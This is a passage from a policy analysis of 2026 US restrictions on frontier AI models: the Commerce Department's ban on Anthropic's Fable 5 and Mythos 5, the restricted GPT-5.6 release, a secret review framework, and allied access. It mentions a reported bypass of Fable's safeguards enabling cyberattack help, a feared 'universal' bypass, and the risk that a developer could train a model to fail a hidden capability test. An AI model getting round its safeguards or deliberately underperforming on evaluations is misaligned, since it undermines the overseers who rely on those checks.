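3. Nationality is a good enough guide to who is dangerous.
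4. No milder measure would have dealt with the danger in time.

The premise about exports, the legal claim discussed above, has some merit as policy even if it is legally wrong. A working cyberattack tool does the same damage whether a foreigner receives it on a disk or in a chatbot's reply, so a government that controls such tools has reason to care about both. However, this only supports controlling certain answers. The ban on using the models at all depends on the other three premises.

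### How much the models would have helped attackers

Sacks said the reported bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call.

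Anthropic responded by testing whether weaker models could reproduce the findings. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all identify the same software flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic is right, a foreign hacker whom the order barred from Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

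The government's worry is more reasonable if it was about what the bypass might lead to. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans, and Fable has the same abilities behind its safeguards. A person who has found a narrow way past those safeguards may later find a broad one. By June 30, nobody had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. Testing weaker models on the Amazon findings does not show what a universal bypass would do.

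But a broad bypass was also possible on the day Fable launched, before anyone had reported anything, and it was still possible on July 1. Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised to cooperate, but neither step rules out a broad bypass. If that possibility justified the order, Commerce should not have withdrawn it, and if it did not, the government needed more than the Amazon report. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible additional reason, citing anonymous and unconfirmed claims that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the bypass.

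Kessler told Congress that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their reported view is in tension with the government's case, although safeguards that strong can still be too weak for a model this capable. Commerce has not said how strong they need to be.

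The premise is easier to accept for Mythos 5, because its users had fewer safeguards to get past. But Mythos 5 had few users, and Anthropic had vetted them. The order also left out Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of unknown flaws. Officials may have trusted Preview's users, but then they could have treated the first users of Mythos 5 the same way.

Some observers suspected that the order's real target was Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. His department had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a divided appeals panel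 in Washington has allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. These rulings concern a different department and a different decision, so they aren't evidence of bad faith at Commerce, though they make it easier to imagine. The report from Amazon also gave officials a genuine reason to look into Fable.

### Nationality as a guide to risk

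Nationality has some merit as a criterion. Foreign governments can order their citizens to help their intelligence services, and the FBI can arrest a hacker in Ohio much more easily than one in Pyongyang. Export law has also classified people by citizenship for decades, so officials and companies know how to apply such rules.

A trait can be linked to danger and still be almost useless for identifying dangerous people. Suppose that one foreign user in 100,000 is a serious attacker, compared with one American user in a million. Foreigners would be ten times as likely to be serious attackers, but 99,999 of every 100,000 people the ban excluded would be harmless. If a foreign government employs the remaining one, he is also the person best able to obtain an American identity.

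Deemed-export rules normally distinguish between foreign nationals by country, so a Canadian needs far fewer licences than a Russian. The June order treated them alike. Two weeks later, Lutnick restored access for both American and foreign employees of approved organisations, apparently without distinguishing between countries. Commerce had evidently concluded that an employer's screening was a better guide than nationality to who should have access.

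The order shut out foreign organizations working on the same problem as the US government, although a single sentence could have exempted them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The order also blocked the EU's cybersecurity agency from using Mythos, which Anthropic had offered it shortly before.

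A simpler explanation for the choice of nationality may be that export law gave Commerce no power to order a recall. According to Sacks, officials wanted Anthropic to fix Fable or take it off the market. Export law does not let Commerce stop an American company from serving Americans at home, but it did let officials forbid service to foreigners, with immediate effect and criminal penalties. If they knew that Anthropic could not separate the two groups, the ban was a recall in practice. Whether they knew this is not on record. If this explanation is right, the premise about nationality was there to satisfy the statute, and nobody at Commerce had to believe that foreigners were the main danger.

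### Whether a milder measure would have worked

The administration presents the order as a last resort, saying that it asked first and that Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic maintains that it never received details of the concern and that no disclosed bypass had led to a harmful result. Both accounts could be true if officials made an urgent request without evidence and the company found it unconvincing. The House members asked Commerce when it first raised the matter and whether it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond. Those dates would be the best evidence of whether the order was a last resort.

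Several milder measures were available. Anthropic could have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it repaired the safeguards, as it now does with blocked ones. Commerce could have limited the order to Mythos 5, to the countries listed in § 744.22, or to customers who send the huge numbers of prompts that distillation requires. It could also have given Anthropic a week. Each would have left some risk for a short time. An official who believed that a cyber weapon was in public hands might reasonably have refused to wait, but the less serious the Amazon findings were, the harder that refusal is to justify.

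The solution was one of the milder measures. Anthropic trained a better classifier, the government tested it, and Fable became available again. The administration can fairly reply that the company moved quickly because its best models were offline. Anthropic had offered to cooperate with the government before the order, but it made several of its more specific promises, including dedicated teams and computing power for government testing, only afterward.

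This kind of pressure works without a final decision on whether it is lawful. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that the administration then bypassed its own framework and used the fastest and least accountable power it had. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, he answered that developers who skip the voluntary review now know his agency can restrict their models by other means.

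## GPT-5.6 and the unpublished US review framework

Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, the US government restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies on June 26, 2026, and to the public on July 9. At the time, officials were still designing the review process that President Trump had ordered on June 2. They finished it in early August but had not published it by mid-October.

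### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of Trump's order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns the defence of American computer systems. Section 3, which covers new models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a secret test of a model's hacking ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

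The test concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order as written would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The order also doesn't limit the review to American developers. A French company could in theory ask the NSA whether its unreleased model qualifies, although it might hesitate to show the model to a foreign intelligence agency.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public gets access after those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model first. Journalists often incorrectly describe the government's access period as 30 days before public release, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) does. The lobbying firm BGR's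 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no condition about nationality, so it does not exclude a Canadian power company, for example. But its drafters were evidently thinking of American organizations, since it also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

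The clause ruling out mandatory licensing states only that nothing "in this section" authorises such a requirement, and Section 5 preserves every power agencies have under other laws. Commerce therefore did not violate the order when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also gives private parties no right to enforce the order in court, so a developer pressured by officials could not use the clause to sue them.

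The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. The review would miss models if a major developer declined to take part or if officials defined coverage too narrowly, and it would miss risks if 30 days was too short to find them. Storing details of unreleased models in government systems would also make those systems a target for hackers.

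### Thirteen days of limited access

OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 for the government about a month before the launch. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A day later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Unlike either office, Lutnick can impose export controls, and he had just done so.

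A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's own results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while writing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below the "critical" level in its internal safety rules.

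The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. This is harder to explain, because OpenAI describes Terra as roughly equal to its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. But OpenAI also says all three versions get much better at hacking when they have more time to reason, so officials may have had some reason to include the smaller ones.

OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg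 and Nolan (2026) describe a procedure in which OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. If officials could reject a name, this procedure amounted to government approval.

The companies got GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI did not name them, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes them as a small set of US companies. OpenAI complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from "global partners", among others. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that only approved organisations got versions with relaxed safeguards.

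Late on July 7, OpenAI announced a public launch on July 9 and said it was "expanding preview access globally now", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. This is the first sign of access outside the US, though some foreign customers may have had it earlier. If none did, foreign customers waited about eleven days longer than the first American companies and got access about two days before the general public. After July 9, OpenAI's ordinary list of supported countries applied.

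The government had GPT-5.6 for about a month and the partners had it for 13 days, so before any framework existed, the model had gone through much the same sequence that the order describes. Under the May draft, the government could have kept it for another 60 days. That would have delayed the public release to early September, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

A delay before launch disrupts customers much less than a recall like that of Claude Fable 5, because no product depends on the new model yet. Few people outside OpenAI therefore had reason to complain, which makes this kind of restriction easier for a government to repeat.

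### Did the government approve the release?

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" after more testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for assessing models. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed the wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

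OpenAI, by contrast, said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes. Neither side has published a list of the changes.

The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask. But OpenAI had a finished model, said publicly that it wanted to release it to everyone, and held it back until officials were satisfied. It is hard to believe that the company alone decided the timing.

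A similar dispute followed over who chooses a model's first users. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The White House again replied that it doesn't approve releases, which didn't fully answer the report, because a government can choose a model's first users without approving its public release.

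CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that week. Quartz (2026), summarising CNBC, says the programme would create a central body with authority over partners, whose approval companies would need before including a partner in any launch. *Gold Eagle* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a more modest announced purpose, which was to run a clearinghouse that pools and ranks software flaws and coordinates repairs. Section 2 of the executive order calls for such a clearinghouse but does not cover choosing a model's users. Section 3 does, but under it the government is supposed to "collaborate" with developers.

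CNBC's report relied on two anonymous sources, but the evidence can look stronger because several outlets repeated it. The report is believable for that summer, given what is known about GPT-5.6 and about Lutnick's list of organisations for Claude Mythos 5. By December, the government's control looked less complete, because Anthropic itself was taking applications for Mythos and involved the government only in the highest tier.

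### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. White House staff went through the final version with companies the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Nvidia also took part and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

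The order requires secrecy for the hacking test but not for the framework. The official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them. That reason doesn't apply to how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can object to the result.

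Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who were briefed on the meetings and spoke to Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*). They said it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". National security risks could include more than hacking, so the framework may cover some models that the June order did not. It may also leave out open models that the order covered, since the order made no exception for them.

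The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them once they have been released. This makes some sense, since nobody can recall published weights. But for the same reason, a review of an open model could only work before release, and the government has chosen not to conduct one. The exclusion reassures foreign users, who can keep downloading American open models without wondering whether they need US government approval. It also spares Nvidia, which publishes open models and whose chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before.

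Other security terms require the models to stay in high-security environments during the 30 days, with access limited to a few employees and recorded in detailed logs. These precautions partly address the Congressional Research Service's worry about theft, although a log helps mainly after a leak, by showing who had access. Various officials share the review, instead of one agency. According to Axios, officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a late version gives a better picture of what the public will get, but any serious problem is then found after the developer has planned its launch, when a delay is most disruptive.

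Companies that were not at the meeting did not learn the terms. Many developers with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, but those that are catching up can't tell how close they are to the threshold. Potential users know even less. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls trusted-partner status perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and describes widespread confusion about the programme.

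Foreign governments don't know whether they can qualify as trusted partners. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and Britain, which did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, companies could not do what OpenAI did in May, when it gave the European Commission a cybersecurity model on its own initiative.

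### The autumn releases and Congress

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Both are generally available, so the framework has not kept the strongest public models off the market. It is much harder to tell whether the framework delayed or changed them. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell from a launch date whether a model was covered, whether the government used its 30 days, or what it asked the developer to fix. A launch without visible trouble could follow a smooth review or hardly any review.

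The treatment of foreign government bodies gives a little more evidence. ENISA got access to Astra within about a week of its public release, but in September it did not have access to the restricted Mythos 5.1, and Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't either. This is consistent with a system in which allies can test models once they are public but are not guaranteed access before then. It is also consistent with a cautious company making its own choices.

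Congress has several AI proposals before it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 sets out rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. In August, the Center for American Progress described two newly introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the government's power over models. Several senators had also written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

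The centre wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure would also help foreign customers, who would at least know what happened and how long the restriction may last.

### Licensing in all but name?

Many critics of the administration call the result a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when the public can have a model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

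OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to anyone on June 26 without a licence. On the day of the public launch, the Congressional Research Service described the order as broadly continuing a voluntary approach. OpenAI also presented its restraint as voluntary and temporary, meant to cover the weeks before the framework was ready.

Just Security adds that the administration could not create a mandatory permit without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. This is probably correct, but courts can act only if someone sues, and they have nothing to strike down if a company agrees to a request. After the June order against Anthropic, a developer also had reason to expect that refusing could have worse consequences than a delay.

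On the evidence, "licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 episode fairly well. Officials ruled on individual customers, and OpenAI waited for their decisions before launching. It is less certain that the term fits the months since August, because the public evidence doesn't show the government holding back a particular release under the finished framework.

The label is too generous in one respect, because an ordinary licensing office publishes its criteria, decides within some period and gives reasons that an applicant can challenge. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the June approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and secretly refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has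 happened, but outsiders could not easily discover it if it did. A bank in Warsaw would have even less chance of learning why a competitor in New York had received a model first.

A government can publish deadlines and a route of appeal while keeping its test questions secret. The administration has not explained why it withholds the deadlines and appeal route. Some defenders of the restrictions would argue that published rules are too slow for models that change every few months. The source who spoke to Axios in June said that careful handling is "what's happening with models of that caliber". The defenders' argument has some merit, since publishing BIS's chip thresholds encouraged companies to design around them.

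Others object to the restrictions themselves. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. David Sacks made a similar point in late June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A single 13-day delay is unlikely to change many purchasing decisions, but uncertainty about whether the next one will last 13 days or three months might, especially for a foreign company choosing a supplier for several years.

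### The EU's published powers

The European Union also claims power over frontier models, but it sets out that power in a statute, the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of the supervision.

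| | US framework of August 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models at the state of the art that pose national security risks; the threshold is secret | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk |
| Open models | Excluded | Included, with lighter duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | On demand, for an evaluation under Article 92 |
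| Power to stop a model | None in the order, though export law remains available | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market |
| Penalty | None stated | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Appeal | None stated | EU courts |

The EU does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The developer has to assess and reduce the risks itself, and the AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. Under Article 93, it can also require a company to take a model off the market. On paper, this power is stronger than any in Trump's order. A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $600 million for refusing to comply.

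The Commission could only begin using these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, around when the White House completed its framework. They are largely untested, whereas the American government had already kept two models offline and held back a third. The published definition of "systemic risk" also leaves the Commission a good deal of room for judgement, but a developer can read it, argue that its model falls outside it and take the dispute to a judge.

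The European Commission can remove an American model from the European market, but the AI Act gives it no power to make a company sell one there. If Anthropic or the White House decides to give American partners a model first, European officials can request documents about models on their market, but they can't order the developer to give a European hospital access. American officials can influence who receives an American model anywhere in the world, because the developer and usually the weights are in the United States.

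## Allies ask for access as trusted partners

On June 15, 2026, three days after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, G7 leaders began a summit in Evian, France. Several governments wanted the United States to exempt "trusted partners" from the ban, but the summit ended on June 17 without an agreement. Some allied institutions have since gained access to restricted models, one at a time, but no known agreement with the US government guarantees that they will keep it.

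### What governments asked for at Evian

The host, President Emmanuel Macron of France, said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI for itself. As Newsday (2026) reports, he called it a "good thing" that American officials took the dangers of frontier models seriously, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". He wanted the democracies' security agencies to start by cooperating on cybersecurity. He also warned that US AI companies could lose value if someone could switch off their customers' access like a light. He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

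Delegates discussed the idea of "trusted partners" at the opening dinner, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing three unnamed diplomats, reports that a limited number of partners would have been exempt from the ban. One of the diplomats said these could be countries or companies. If Germany were a trusted partner, officials in Berlin could perhaps decide which German hospitals and utilities needed a model most. If the United States approved companies instead, a German carmaker might get access while Germany's cybersecurity agency did not.

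Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the trusted-partner idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure, and argues that it divides the Western allies into ranks. They were already divided, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to organisations in only some allied countries. With a published list of partners, each country would at least have known its status.

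*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data, "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate". The passages Bitter quotes contain no promise of access, although impartially evaluating a model is hard without it. Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks.

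At the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyse risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said of the discussion, "I think the consensus was we need something."

### Who has gained access since

Lutnick's June 26 letter, covered by CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), approved the first "trusted partners", all of them American. After he lifted the order, ordinary foreign customers no longer needed an exemption, but allies still wanted access to Mythos and wanted to test new models before their public release.

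| Who | Known access by December 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber, since May | OpenAI offered it voluntarily |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, since September | Defensive use only for Mythos 5 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview in April; developers may again share new models before release, since October | Each developer decides whether to share |
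| Organisations in Japan, South Korea and India | Places in Project Glasswing, offered in June | Anthropic approves each one and sets security requirements |
| United Arab Emirates | Not among the countries reported in the June expansion | None known |

Most of this did not result from Evian. OpenAI approached the Commission in May, and Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing before the US order. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is the most likely to have come from the talks, but the Commission had been negotiating for it since the spring. It is unclear whether the governments of Japan, South Korea and India have access, or only companies such as Hitachi. The pressure for a general exemption has probably eased since October, when Anthropic began taking applications for Mythos from security teams in the countries it supports.

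The United Arab Emirates asked for a share in making the rules, which goes further than asking for a licence to use a model. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, said in July that trusted partners should take part in controlling such technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). No other official quoted that summer made this request as directly.

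Even a close ally like Britain can have insecure access. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request became public on September 24, two days after Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. He defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

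The institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, so either the Americans had finished their own tests by then or the policy was newer than the official implied. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. It said that only certain US organisations could use that model and that it was working with the government to add international partners as quickly as possible.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays an October 11 *Telegraph* report that the administration had reversed its request. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed the report. The reversal lets American developers share models early without angering the administration, but doesn't oblige them to. Britain lost and regained its priority for early access through informal decisions, with the reversal coming 17 days after news of the request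 broke. A country with a smaller testing institute and less support in Washington could hardly count on such a quick reversal.

The known cases therefore look like separate decisions that companies made with the US government's consent, or at least without its objection, and they do not amount to a scheme that a country can join.

### Selling AI abroad while restricting it

The US government restricted some models while urging the same countries to buy more American AI. The American AI Exports Program promotes the "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working system. NYU DRI's *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* explains that companies form consortia to sell the stack, and that the government can also help assemble a consortium for a single project, such as industrial AI in Germany.

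In India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, presented several additions to the programme, including loans and other financing, technical volunteers from the Peace Corps, and a plan to build partner countries' leading AI companies into the American packages. He defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A country can own chips and a data centre, but customers can only use the leading closed models, not own them. Kratsios also said buyers could keep sensitive data within their borders, which protects the data but doesn't stop anyone from switching off the model.

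The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a bilateral agreement on science and technology, with Britain in September 2025 and later signed others with Japan and South Korea. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*, Japan and South Korea will coordinate AI exports with the United States and strengthen their protection of technology. Their AI safety institutes will work with the American one, CAISI, on measurement and standards. That could help them argue for access later, since officials can more easily trust a foreign test if it measures the same thing in the same way as their own.

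Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, comes closest to a promise of access. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Its founding declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, lists "frontier foundation models" among the areas for partnership. The signatories also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which commits them only to try. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or make clear whether signing makes a country one. It also provides no way for a signatory to complain if it doesn't get access.

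| Initiative | What participants undertake | What it offers on access to models |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | US agencies help companies sell and finance AI packages abroad | Commercial sales |
| Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and South Korea | Coordinate exports, protect technology, develop standards | Nothing specific in the White House's summary |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Cooperate on supply chains and on protecting sensitive technology | An effort to provide access to trusted partners |
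| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | Support growth-friendly regulation, investment and joint research | An intention to expand access to computing power and advance innovation in models |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility | None reported |

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on June 25, when both Claude models were still offline because of the US order. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. At the same event, 35 countries and regions signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The statement uses the verbs "support", "plan", "intend" and "aspire", and does not commit any signatory to supplying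 a model to anyone.

Thirteen days after the US government imposed the broadest restriction on a frontier model so far, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, told the audience that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

The United States and nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on November 15. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The State Department proposed five working groups, but the signers did not adopt a common list of controlled items or binding restrictions on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site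 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission planned to sign later that week, although some EU members worried that the US proposals were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate.

### Does "weaponised interdependence" fit?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. When SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks in 2012, under American and European pressure, those banks could no longer easily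 do business abroad.

The June order is an example of a chokepoint. A few American companies make the best models, the Commerce Department had legal means to threaten them, and a single letter disconnected users worldwide within hours. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, described the order as "inaugurating an era" in which the United States weaponises its AI against traditional allies (Osmonbekov, 2026, in *Making China the elephant in the room*).

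The panopticon effect is also possible, because a provider can see the prompts that foreign ministries and companies send. No known facts suggest that the US government used the order to read them, but suspicion alone can drive customers away. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls being acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance. An early report wrongly claimed that the National Security Agency was tapping directly into internet companies' servers. European customers looked for alternatives anyway, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two transatlantic arrangements for transferring data.

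Hosted models lack SWIFT's network effect, though. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival with better software is of little use until most of them switch. A hospital can replace its model without other hospitals doing the same, because a model works equally well however few people use it. American leverage therefore depends mainly on how much better the American models are, and it will shrink if other developers catch up.

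Farrell and Newman are also mainly interested in coercion, where a state uses its control of a hub to change another state's behaviour. Lutnick made demands of Anthropic in June, but he is not reported to have made any of France or Japan, whose citizens lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. "Weaponised" is too strong a word for that, though it would fit if the United States offered access in exchange for, say, weaker European rules on AI. The EU seems to have considered this possibility. Discussing a planned dialogue with Washington on models, chips and cybersecurity, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation", Axios reported.

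American officials use the same idea against China. When India joined Pax Silica in February, Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency", according to the Lokmat Times headline *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. At the Hudson Institute, he accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash" and called for American-led systems to become "the global default". If that happens, other countries will depend on the United States instead and will have to hope that it shows more restraint than he expects of China.

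### Conditions or guarantees

The first American argument for conditional access is security. Helberg said in June that the government was taking a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models, so that nobody would attack friends and partners with them. A State Department representative added that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). On this view, giving an ally early access adds another place from which a model could leak, so a government that wants access should first show that it can keep the model secure.

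A stronger argument against guarantees is that they would cover models nobody has built yet. If the United States promised its allies access to every future Claude or GPT model, and the next one turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, the United States would have to break its promise or export a dangerous model. France would probably not accept such an obligation for its own technology either.

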